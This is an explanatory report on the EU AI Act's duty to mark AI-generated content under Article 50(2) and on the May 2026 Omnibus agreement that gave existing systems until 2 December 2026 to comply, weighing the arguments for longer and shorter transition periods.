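# The May 2026 EU deal on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content

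## The duty to mark AI-generated content and the law that changed its date

On 7 May 2026, negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to give some providers of generative AI four more months to comply with a new legal duty. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. The original deadline for all providers was 2 August 2026. The agreement moved it to 2 December 2026, but only for systems on the EU market before 2 August. Systems that entered the market on or after 2 August had to comply from their first day.

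On 2 December, Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, an issue of her newsletter on AI law, that the transition period had ended. She wrote that providers that do not mark AI-generated content now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The agreement did not change the wording of the duty, which dates from 2024.

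### What Article 50(2) requires

The provision is only three sentences long in the official consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, but almost every phrase needs interpretation. The main aid is the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it reads Article 50. The Guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began to apply, and deferred formal adoption until the translations were ready.

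The duty falls on the provider of an AI system, meaning the company or body that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duty applies even if the system is free, as some image generators are. It also applies to a provider based outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, though incidental or unauthorised use there is not enough by itself.

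A company can become a provider without having trained a model from scratch. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that modifies another company's generative system with new training data and offers the result under its own name. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* argues that the businesses most likely to be caught unprepared are those that have built something around another company's model, such as a branded image tool or a utility that drafts and summarises. Such a business may rely on marks that the model's developer already applies, but it must be able to show that those marks meet the legal standard.

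The duty covers only audio, images, video and text, but the European Commission reads these categories broadly. Video includes virtual reality, and text includes any sequence of characters or numbers that a person can read for its meaning. The duty applies to content that AI has manipulated as well as content it has generated, so a real photograph altered by an AI system can need a mark, as can a document written partly by a person and partly by a machine. Some output is excluded because people never see it or do not need to judge its origin. This includes single words and icons, messages between machines, and the intermediate material of a film production, although the finished film does need a mark. Source code, which AI systems now write in large amounts, is also excluded, including the comments that programmers read.

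Providers must mark the remaining content in a "machine-readable format", which the European Commission takes to mean that software can find and extract the mark without human help. A visible caption does not meet this requirement, although a provider may add one. Providers must also make the content "detectable" as artificial, which means giving people access to a detector, software that checks content for the provider's mark and returns an answer that a person can understand. Someone still has to run the detector to find out whether content carries the mark.

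The marks and the detector together must have four qualities, and the Commission defines each of them:

- Effective: the provider's solution can find its own marks and so enables people to tell the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: it tells the two apart accurately under normal conditions, across the whole variety of content that the system produces.
- Robust: it still does so after ordinary alterations to the content, and after deliberate attacks on the mark.
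- Interoperable: it works together with the solutions of other providers, so that people can detect AI-generated content whichever marking technique lies behind it.

Providers must give their marks these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", and may take into account the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot use a shortage of engineers as an excuse, but no provider has to use a method that is experimental or not yet available. Cost can lower the requirement where a mark would add little. For instance, simple metadata may be enough for a car's navigation system if the output cannot leave the vehicle. Strictly technical output that stays among a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned may need no mark. A scene that a video game generates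 live and never stores may also need no mark, if marking it is not feasible and the players know that AI made it.

This qualifying language protects providers from demands that no technology can meet. It also makes the duty hard to plan for, because the standard changes with the state of the art, which the law does not describe.

Providers are exempt from marking output if the system only assists with standard editing, if it does not substantially alter the material it received, or if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. In the Commission's shared list of examples for the two editing exceptions, spellchecking, noise reduction, red-eye removal and turning a black-and-white picture into colour need no mark, but summarising a text, replacing a face or changing the shape of someone's body does. If one program does both kinds of work, the provider has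 to mark only the substantial changes. Interpretations differ on AI translation, which the Commission lists as exempt, while Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's table of the rules, includes translations among the changes that need a mark.

### Marking and labelling

Article 50 contains three other duties, and the agreement of 7 May gave no extra time for any of them. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to categorise people by their biometric data must inform the people exposed to it. The third duty, in Article 50(4), is the most similar to marking and the easiest to confuse with it.

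Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people or bodies that use an AI system professionally, to label two kinds of AI-generated or manipulated content. The first is deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The second is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or public health, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals are mostly exempt. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is not a deployer, but someone who regularly earns money that way is.

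The provider applies a mark, which is a signal meant for software. The deployer must add a label, which is a notice meant for people. People must be able to notice the label without any tool, no later than when they first see or hear the content.

A single picture can require both a machine-readable mark and a label. One of the European Commission's examples of a deepfake is an image of two real professional footballers in front of what looks like a stadium. If a sports magazine makes such a picture with a commercial image generator and publishes it online, the company that offers the generator is the provider and must ensure that the picture carries the mark. The magazine is the deployer and must tell its readers that AI made or altered the picture. The mark does not fulfil the magazine's duty, because readers cannot see it. If the magazine had built the generator itself, it would be responsible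 for both the mark and the label. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, another of the Commission's examples, needs a mark but no label, since it would not deceive anyone.

Between 2 August and 2 December 2026, the magazine in this example had to label its picture of the footballers, but the company behind the generator did not yet have to mark it if its product was on the market before August. A social network that only passes the picture on is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve the marks they receive, but Article 50 does not oblige them to.

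### Signed metadata and watermarks

The AI Act does not prescribe a marking technique. Its preamble mentions several, and a provider may use one or more of them as long as the result has the required qualities. The two most important are signed metadata and watermarks, which the Code of Practice on marking and labelling combines for most content.

Signed metadata is information about a file's origin, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. Here it records that an AI system made or altered the content, and the signature lets software check that nobody has tampered with the record. The signature does not stop people from removing the metadata, and a screenshot of a marked picture does not carry it. Orrick points out that plain text on a website or in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so it cannot be marked this way.

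A watermark is an imperceptible signal embedded in the content, for instance in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the choice of words in a text. Because it is part of the content, it can remain after the metadata is gone. Only a matching detector can find it, which is one reason why the law requires solutions that work across providers. Jarovsky, like many commentators, calls Article 50(2) the watermarking rule. The name is convenient but too narrow, since watermarks are only one of the permitted techniques.

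### The AI Omnibus and the Code of Practice

The new date was a small part of the AI Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act at more than thirty points. The European Commission's press release on the agreement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), places the law within a wider programme to simplify EU rules and make European business more competitive. The Omnibus postpones the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudifiers", which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The only reason its preamble gives for the transition period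 on marking is that providers needed time to adapt their practices "without disrupting the market".

An EU law of this type begins with a proposal from the Commission. Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council each work out a position on it, and neither can pass the law without the other. Their negotiators usually meet with the Commission behind closed doors to agree on a common text, in talks called trilogues. Any deal they reach is provisional until both institutions formally adopt the text, which takes effect only after publication in the EU's Official Journal.

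The Omnibus passed quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, and the trilogue produced the agreement of 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) approved the agreed text on 16 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Until then, the law still required every provider to comply by 2 August. Companies that had counted on the extra four months since May were relying on a political agreement that became law six days before that deadline.

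A code of practice has a much weaker legal status than a regulation. Under Article 50(7), the Commission must encourage such codes as a practical aid to marking and labelling. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, appointed independent experts to draft the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, and the Commission invited AI providers, developers of marking techniques, civil society organisations and academics to contribute. The final version came out on 10 June 2026.

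Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the authorities will then focus on whether it keeps its commitments. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that its marks are good enough. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may face more requests for information. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's regulation says that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so an authority can find that even a signatory has broken the law.

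## The case for a longer transition

Two proposals would have given providers more time than the 7 May agreement. The European Commission wanted systems already on the market to have until 2 February 2027, two months after the agreed date. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, asked for a twelve-month transition, which would have ended on 2 August 2027. The Commission and CCIA Europe shared several arguments, but not every argument supports the date or the range of systems its advocates proposed.

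### The Commission's six months and the Council's position

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, it kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50 and gave six extra months only to systems on the market before then. It had considered a longer period. Nine days before the proposal, the law firm CMS published *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), its summary of a leaked working draft that gave existing systems a full year, with penalties for missing marks starting on 2 August 2027.

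The final law's brief reason for the transition period, to avoid disrupting the market, was already in the recital on marking in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The explanatory memorandum is more specific, stating that the period was for providers who "need to retroactively include technical solutions" in their systems. The Commission had heard this concern through a call for evidence, an open invitation to comment that ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and drew 513 responses. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), respondents worried about the cost and technical difficulty of adding marks to the output of existing systems.

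Member states asked for more detail, and the European Commission replied at a meeting on 15 December. In its slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the Commission said it expected the Code of Practice to be ready before August. It still proposed the six months because Article 50(2) requires technical measures and providers of existing systems would need more time to adapt once the Code was complete.

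The Commission judged that marking needed six more months without any measurement of the engineering work involved. It carried out no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were "technical in nature". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), notes that not all stakeholders accepted this. The staff document estimates that the changes to the AI Act will save about €297 million to €433 million, but none of that comes from the extra time for marking, for which the Commission had no reliable cost data.

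The Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the six months and the Commission's reason for them in the compromise text it circulated on 18 February 2026. In the recital on high-risk systems, it added a general remark that timely guidance, standards and codes of practice make compliance easier and uneven application less likely. *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (Council of the European Union, 2026) collects replies from 21 governments. Only Poland objected to the recital on marking, calling the matter a "key red line".

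The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and most likely kept the six months, since the Council of the European Union's *Timeline* describes the deal of 7 May as a reduction from that figure. Parliament wanted only three months. The *Timeline* also gives the new period as three months, although 2 August to 2 December is four.

### Industry's request for twelve months

The most detailed request came in January 2026, in CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The association wanted a transition of twelve months instead of six, covering new systems as well as existing ones, and the labelling duty in Article 50(4) as well as the marking duty. Together, these changes would have turned the Commission's proposed concession for older products into a one-year postponement of both duties for everyone.

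CCIA Europe (2026) repeated the request in March, when its AI policy lead, Boniface de Champris, called a twelve-month period "crucial". The German internet industry association eco was less precise. Its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) welcomed the proposed extensions of the AI Act's deadlines in general but considered them insufficient. The law firm William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that industry submissions during the negotiations called even six months too short because the guidance was still changing.

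The agreement did not satisfy these groups. On the day of the deal, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that developers and deployers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". This was fair for new systems and for labelling, but it left out the four months that existing systems had just received for marking. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, both argued that the Omnibus as a whole left too much legal uncertainty.

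### Unfinished guidance

The Code and the Guidelines were supposed to show providers how to comply with Article 50(2). Providers that chose a technique before these documents appeared risked building the wrong thing, but waiting for them would leave little time to comply. In December 2025, CCIA Europe (2025) calculated that the drafting schedule would leave "at best two months" between the final Code and the start of the duty. It added that the Commission had missed its own deadlines for an earlier code.

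Some evidence suggests that companies found the lack of guidance a problem. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to apply parts of the AI Act early. It received 44 responses, and 75% of those who answered the question on challenges named unclear requirements and missing guidance. However, the question covered the whole AI Act, not just marking.

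The final Guidelines came out only on 20 July, so providers who started work earlier could not be sure what an authority would accept. The obvious objection to a longer transition is that they could have started anyway, because the duty had been public since 2024 and the Code is voluntary. The AI Act's preamble names techniques they could have used, and a first draft of the Code was available from December 2025.

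This argument best supports CCIA Europe's wider scope, because new and existing systems needed the same guidance, as did deployers who had to label content. It is less helpful on the length of the delay. By comparison, the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems apply six months after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, or twelve months for AI built into regulated products. Six months from the publication of the Code on 10 June 2026 would have ended on 10 December, eight days after the date the negotiators chose. Six months from the Guidelines would have ended on 20 January 2027, close to the Commission's original date. The case for a delay until the summer of 2027 depends on the industry's view that six months is too short for companies to turn guidance into working products, as CCIA Europe said about the high-risk rules.

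### Systems already in use

The Commission's main argument was that retrofitting is difficult. A company that is still developing a system can plan for marks from the beginning, but one whose system is already on the market has to change it while customers are using it. According to William Fry, the draft Code implied that such a provider would need several layers of marking, embedded metadata, fingerprinting (keeping a record of outputs to recognise them later) and detection tools, as well as new internal procedures and contracts with suppliers.

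Testing adds to the work. Some watermarks alter the way a system generates its output, so the provider must check, across the full range of content the system produces, that its detector finds the mark and that the output is still good. A provider that had not finished by 2 August would have had to withdraw the system from the EU or risk a fine. The Commission presumably wanted to avoid this disruption.

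However, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two years before the original deadline, so companies that launched generators in 2025 knew the duty was coming and could have prepared. The argument is much stronger for products older than the law. In the consultations on the high-risk rules, consumer groups and others warned that slower implementation would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The same could be true of marking, because a company that prepared on time gains nothing when its competitors receive an extension.

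Retrofitting still justifies some delay, but only for existing systems. The Commission limited its proposed delay to those systems, and CCIA Europe's request to include new ones needs a different justification. The right length is harder to determine. The Commission went from twelve months in the leaked draft to six in the proposal, and it published no estimate of the work involved that would support one figure over the other.

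### The missing harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use it, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the 31 August 2025 deadline for the standards the Commission had requested under the AI Act. This delay may seem like a reason to postpone the marking duty too.

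The argument about missing standards does not apply well to marking. The Commission told member states in December 2025 that its requests for standards concerned the requirements for high-risk systems. The missing standards were therefore a reason to postpone those requirements, and the industry used them that way. For marking, CCIA Europe instead based its case on the late Code and Guidelines. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, also asked for deadlines that depend on standards and official guidance, but according to Niestadt it meant the high-risk rules.

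A more careful version of the argument is that providers had nothing that offered the certainty of a standard. The Code cannot offer it, because it creates no presumption of conformity. The AI Act had originally allowed the Commission to give such a code general validity throughout the EU through an implementing act, but the Commission proposed in the Omnibus to delete that power. Providers had reason to dislike this uncertainty, but a delay of six or twelve months would not have ended it, because the requests that the Commission described would not produce a standard for marking. The argument therefore calls for postponing the duty for all systems indefinitely, until someone writes such a standard.

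### Small providers and their suppliers

A small company that builds its product on another company's model often cannot add every kind of mark by itself. For instance, a text watermark can be built into how the model chooses words, which the seller of a writing tool may not control. The seller has to wait for the model's developer to add the mark, get access to a detector and proof that the mark meets the legal standard, and then test whether the mark survives the seller's own software. If both companies have the same deadline and the developer finishes on the last day, the seller will miss the deadline.

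Small-business groups did not make this argument central to their campaign. When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized companies about the AI Act, 30% said they were unsure about its scope and which rules applied, and 18% said they had difficulty obtaining standards, guidance or other tools. These answers show that companies needed help, but not that they specifically needed more time to mark content.

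Companies do depend on their suppliers, but a longer transition for everyone is a poor remedy because the developer would get the same extra months as its customers and could use all of them. A staggered deadline would address the problem better, with developers complying first and the companies that build on their models some months later. Neither the Commission nor CCIA Europe proposed this. CCIA Europe opposed special treatment for smaller companies elsewhere in the Omnibus because it considers size a "deeply flawed" measure of risk.

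The argument does show a weakness in limiting the transition to existing systems. A small company that launched a new writing tool in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day, even if the developer that supplied its model had until December to mark the output of its own chatbot, on the market since 2025. The small company could avoid the problem by choosing a supplier that already marked its output, if a suitable one existed.

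### The risk of poor marking

More time might also lead to better marks. A provider in a hurry may choose a mark that disappears after simple editing, or release a detector that makes too many mistakes. It would then have to replace the faulty mark or detector, and content already in circulation would still carry the old mark. At a CCIA Europe event in late 2025, speakers discussed how the Code could avoid setting technical requirements that would soon be out of date.

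The association was most concerned about text. In January it wrote that marking text presented "tremendous technical challenges" and that research was still at an early stage. It asked the legislators to postpone the duty to mark text until effective solutions existed, and to exempt AI-generated source code altogether, because marks could interfere with how code works. The Commission later excluded source code through its Guidelines, so the industry got this exemption without a change of date.

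The feasibility limit in Article 50(2) already addresses part of this concern, since a provider does not need an extension to be excused from using a method that does not yet work. Delay also makes detection worse, because even a weak mark can still identify some of the content that providers would otherwise leave unmarked during the transition.

If text marking was not ready, the sensible response was to treat text separately. CCIA Europe's objection gives no reason to delay the rules for images, audio or video, and it does not justify a transition of six or twelve months for any type of content. It also leaves open who would decide when a solution had become effective. The Commission had proposed to make that kind of decision itself for the high-risk rules, but CCIA Europe rejected the idea because companies needed fixed dates.

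## The case for an early date

Parliament wanted existing systems to comply with the marking duty by 2 November 2026, three months after the original deadline and one month before the date in the final agreement. Two of its committees wanted no delay, and several organisations outside Parliament opposed postponing any part of the AI Act. Few of them gave reasons specific to marking, although there are good ones.

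### Parliament's three months

Two parliamentary committees, one for the internal market and consumer protection and the other for civil liberties, jointly adopted their position on the Omnibus on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, describes their proposal for marking as "a shorter extension" than the Commission's. The full Parliament adopted the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). That vote covered the whole Omnibus, so it doesn't measure support for the November date.

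The committees changed very little in the Commission's text on marking. In the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), they kept the recital about giving providers time to adapt without disrupting the market, but replaced six months with three without giving a reason. In the report's explanatory statement, the co-rapporteurs who led the work, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right EPP and Michael McNamara of the liberal group Renew, defended the postponement of the high-risk rules, arguing that standards and guidelines were late. They did not include marking in the list of their other main changes.

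The co-rapporteurs didn't mention marking after the committee vote either. Kokalari said she wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". McNamara welcomed a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept, and singled out the ban on nudifiers. A compromise between members who wanted six months and members who wanted none would explain the three months, but neither co-rapporteur described it that way.

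The November date would have given providers more time than "three months" suggests. A provider that waited for the final Code of Practice on 10 June would have had almost five months to comply, and one that waited for the Guidelines on 20 July would have had fifteen weeks.

### The committees that wanted no transition

Other committees can send the responsible committees a non-binding opinion. Two such opinions proposed deleting the transition period for marking, which would have required every provider to comply by 2 August 2026.

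The Committee on Legal Affairs adopted its opinion on 24 February by 18 votes to 6. The majority included members of the EPP, the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and the Left, and all six opponents came from two groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Patriots for Europe. The committee accepted the later dates for high-risk rules and even proposed another 24 months for micro-enterprises with high-risk systems, so it evidently thought that marking could start on time even if other duties could not. It gave no justification for this, although it justified several of its other amendments.

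The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026), which passed on 5 March with 18 votes in favour, none against and 3 abstentions, went further and rejected both the transition for marking and the delay of the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed to give up its power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, and the opinion would have kept that power. Providers would have had less time but more legal certainty once the Commission approved a code. The committee did not explain its position on marking either.

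Members of the largest political groups were willing to support opinions that kept the 2 August date, so keeping it was not a fringe position. However, members vote on an opinion as a whole, so these results do not prove that 18 members of each committee cared about the marking date.

### Critics outside Parliament

Data protection authorities came close to asking for an early date. On 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the Omnibus. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported efforts to solve practical problems with the AI Act but warned that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, they accepted that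 some reasons for delay were "at least partially objective". They also invited the legislators to consider whether it would be "appropriate and feasible" to keep the original timeline for certain obligations, "e.g. on transparency".

It is uncertain whether the authorities meant the marking obligation. The passage concerns the timeline for the high-risk rules, which include their own transparency requirements, but Article 50 is also about transparency. An article on the legal news site Mondaq applies the authorities' concern to both the high-risk rules and the watermarking obligation. Abreu Advogados (2026), a Portuguese law firm, also mentions the new marking date directly before the authorities' concern. Even if these lawyers are right, the authorities only asked the legislators to consider keeping the date.

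Consumer groups were firmer but less specific. BEUC (2026), the European Consumer Organisation, told the trilogue negotiators that it opposed delaying the AI Act's application "in general", which would include marking. When Parliament adopted its position, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, complained that it "delays key safeguards, weakens transparency and creates major loopholes". His examples were toys, smartwatches and medical devices, which have more to do with the high-risk rules than with marking.

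On 11 February 2026, the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) published an appeal from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals against a "rollback of transparency requirements". The requirement they were defending is Article 49(2), under which providers must register certain systems in a public database even though they consider them not to be high-risk. Article 49(2) does not concern marking, so the appeal is not evidence of opposition to the transition period.

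Authors had a more direct interest in marking, because AI-generated texts compete with theirs. In *The importance of acting quick; but for who?* (2026), its statement on the 7 May agreement, the European Writers' Council conceded that tools for watermarking and detecting AI-generated text were "still limited in some areas". The Council, a federation of 52 writers' and translators' organisations, wanted legislators to fund research and improve the tools. It objected to the postponement of the rules on "security and high-risk uses". Its argument applies just as well to marking, but it did not ask for an earlier marking date.

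The Greens, whose members had supported both committee opinions, did not mention marking in their response to the deal. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) celebrates the ban on nudifiers and criticises attempts to exempt German industry. Most critics considered the four months for marking a minor issue compared with the high-risk rules. Many of their objections are therefore not objections to the transition period, and the case for an early date depends on arguments about marking itself.

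### Two years' notice

The original timetable already gave providers two years to prepare for marking, and the six extra months the Commission proposed would have lengthened that by a quarter. Several providers were marking some of their output before the duty applied, which suggests that they could do at least part of the work without a final Code.

Industry replied that companies could not build to a requirement whose details were missing. Some academics have a similar concern. Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that certain transparency requirements in the AI Act may affect innovation and asked the legislator to define the Act's terms, including "transparency".

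But providers did not need the missing details for every task. A provider could list its generative products, ask its suppliers about their marks and start attaching signed metadata to image files without knowing how the Commission would interpret "robust". It had better reasons to wait before choosing a watermark for text or designing a public detector.

The example of companies that already marked their output also has limits. A company that marks its pictures may not mark its text or offer the detector the duty requires. Another may have fewer engineers or depend on a supplier that applies no marks. Two years' notice is a strong argument against the twelve months that CCIA Europe wanted, but a weaker one against three or four months.

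### Content that providers cannot mark later

Once a user has downloaded an AI-generated picture and posted it on several websites, the provider no longer controls the copies and usually doesn't know where they are. It can add a mark to a version on its own servers, but not to those copies. Adding a watermark to text later is even harder, because the provider would have to rewrite the text.

Delay therefore does permanent harm, because later compliance does not mark the images already produced. Suppose an image generator has been on the market since 2025 and produces one million unmarked images a day. If it starts marking on 2 November 2026 instead of 2 August, it will have produced another 92 million unmarked images. The figure rises to 122 million with a deadline of 2 December, and to 184 million with the Commission's date of 2 February 2027.

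Fingerprinting could partly solve this problem, but neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's amendment required providers to keep the necessary records of their output during the transition.

Marks on AI-generated content are mainly useful when they are present. A journalist who finds one can confirm that a particular picture came from an AI system, and loses that chance if the provider did not mark the picture. Supporters of a longer transition can correctly answer that years of unmarked AI content were already in circulation before August 2026, so a missing mark could never prove that a person had made a picture, and a few more months hardly change this. But those older pictures do not make a mark on a new picture less useful to the journalist who finds it.

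Labels could not replace marking by the provider during the transition, even though the labelling duty still applied from August. That duty covers only professional deployers, and a person who makes a fake video to deceive voters is unlikely to label it. Marking by the provider doesn't depend on the user's honesty, at least until the user tries to remove the mark.

The size of the loss is much less certain than its permanence. It depends on how much content came from existing systems that did not yet mark their output, how many marks would have survived normal use, and how often anyone would have checked for them.

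The loss from waiting was also greatest where marking already worked. A provider that waited until December left images unmarked that it could have marked in August. Less was lost by waiting if no available watermark could handle a type of text. Parliament's amendment, like the Commission's proposal, still set a single date for all types of content.

### Fairness between competitors

BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that dominant firms from outside Europe had the most to gain from the Omnibus. It also warned that reopening the AI Act would "undermine compliance efforts that responsible businesses have made". Both complaints were about the whole Omnibus, but they can be tested against the marking rules.

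A company that developed a way to mark its images in 2025 paid for the work earlier than a competitor that waited, and may have lost customers who preferred unmarked images. An extension lets the competitor postpone both the expense and the risk of losing customers. The early company still has less work left, provided its technique meets the final guidance. The more lasting problem is that an extension gives companies less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

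Limiting the extension to existing systems also favoured established companies over start-ups. This partly supports BEUC's point about dominant firms, as well as the view of critics cited in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) that Europe was giving in to Big Tech. However, small European companies with older products received the same extension and may have needed it more.

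CCIA Europe's proposal would have removed this inequality by giving new systems twelve months as well, but it would have left much more content unmarked. The Legal Affairs and Culture committees would have removed it by giving nobody extra time. Parliament's compromise kept it but limited it to three months.

### The credibility of deadlines

Campaigners were worried about a delay before the Commission proposed one. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that 43 associations wrote to three commissioners on 9 July 2025, asking them not to delay or reopen the AI Act. The associations were especially concerned about pressure for a "stop the clock" mechanism. If legislators move deadlines whenever companies say they are not ready, companies may put more effort into lobbying than complying.

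This concern applies less to marking than to the AI Act as a whole. The marking deadline moved once, by a few months and only for existing systems, while the deadline for high-risk uses such as employment moved by sixteen months for everyone. A deadline that many companies miss can also damage a law, because authorities must then either punish widespread violations or ignore them.

The co-rapporteurs replaced the Commission's flexible start for the high-risk rules with fixed dates to protect the rules' credibility. They also wanted the Commission to have its support measures ready in time to avoid further delays. Every proposal for marking already had a fixed date, so the remaining question was whether providers had a good enough reason to miss the first one. They had a reason for a short extension because the Code and Guidelines were late, but neither document explains why they would have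 needed until February 2027.

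## The agreement of 7 May and the systems it covers

By April 2026, Parliament and the Council differed by only about three months on how much extra time providers of existing systems should get to start marking AI-generated content. Providers nearly got none, because negotiations on the whole Omnibus broke down over AI in machinery and other products.

### The April breakdown and the May agreement

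The trilogue of 28 April was the second and last scheduled, according to *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), a commentary from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. It lasted twelve hours and ended early the next morning without a deal. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) quotes an official from Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, as saying, "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament."

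The negotiators had already agreed on new dates for the high-risk rules, but they could not agree on AI systems inside products that other EU safety laws cover. A machine with an AI safety component, for example, fell under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, and the negotiators had to decide how the two would fit together. Conventus Law (2026) found the breakdown in the talks striking because the dispute "was not about whether to delay".

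A longer stalemate could still have stopped the delays from taking effect in time. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) pointed out that some high-risk systems might have to comply by the original date of 2 August. Providers of existing image generators and chatbots faced the same risk, because their transition period was part of the same law. Without a deal before the summer, they would have had to mark their output from August, although both Parliament and the Council had voted to give them more time.

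Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*, expected the next meeting in about two weeks, but the negotiators met sooner and reached an agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing, in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expected the Commission to adopt more detailed rules on overlaps with other product laws by August 2027.

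The agreed date for marking, 2 December 2026, was one month later than Parliament had proposed and two months earlier than the Commission had. The talks were closed, so it is unclear whether Parliament gave up anything in return for the earlier date. The date may simply have been convenient. The ban on nudifiers and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material starts on the same day, and the first of the postponed high-risk rules follow exactly one year later.

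The ban took effect on 2 December for every system, but the deadline for marking depended on when a system was launched. The provider of an image generator on the EU market since 2025 had until 2 December to start marking its pictures and to have adequate safeguards against prohibited ones. The provider of a generator launched in September 2026 had the same deadline for the safeguards but had to mark its pictures from the day it launched.

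### From political agreement to law

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. They signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the marking duty was due to apply.

An EU regulation enters into force twenty days after publication unless it sets another date. The Omnibus would then have taken effect on 13 August, and the original deadline would have applied to every provider for eleven days. The legislators avoided this with a clause that brought the regulation into force on the third day after publication, 27 July, "as a matter of urgency".

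The European Commission had to advise companies before the new deadline was certain. Its *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a set of answers for companies considering the Code, first said that all systems had to comply from 2 August, regardless of when they entered the market. It then explained that the Omnibus, "if adopted", would give providers of existing systems until 2 December. Both statements were correct at the time, but a company that read only the first would have thought it had no extra time.

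### The wording of Article 111(4)

The Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date of Article 50 but added an exception in Article 111, the part of the AI Act that deals with systems and models already on the market. The new Article 111(4) applies to providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, if the systems "have been placed on the market before 2 August 2026". These providers have until 2 December 2026 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply with Article 50(2)".

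The exception applies to providers but does not apply to deployers. It covers "general-purpose AI systems", which can serve many different purposes, such as large chatbots. The four types of content are the same as in Article 50(2), and the legislators made no distinction between them.

Whether a system qualified for the extra time usually depended on when it was "placed on the market", meaning first launched in the EU. That launch had to take place by 1 August 2026. Launch dates elsewhere did not matter, nor did the date on which the company finished developing or testing the system.

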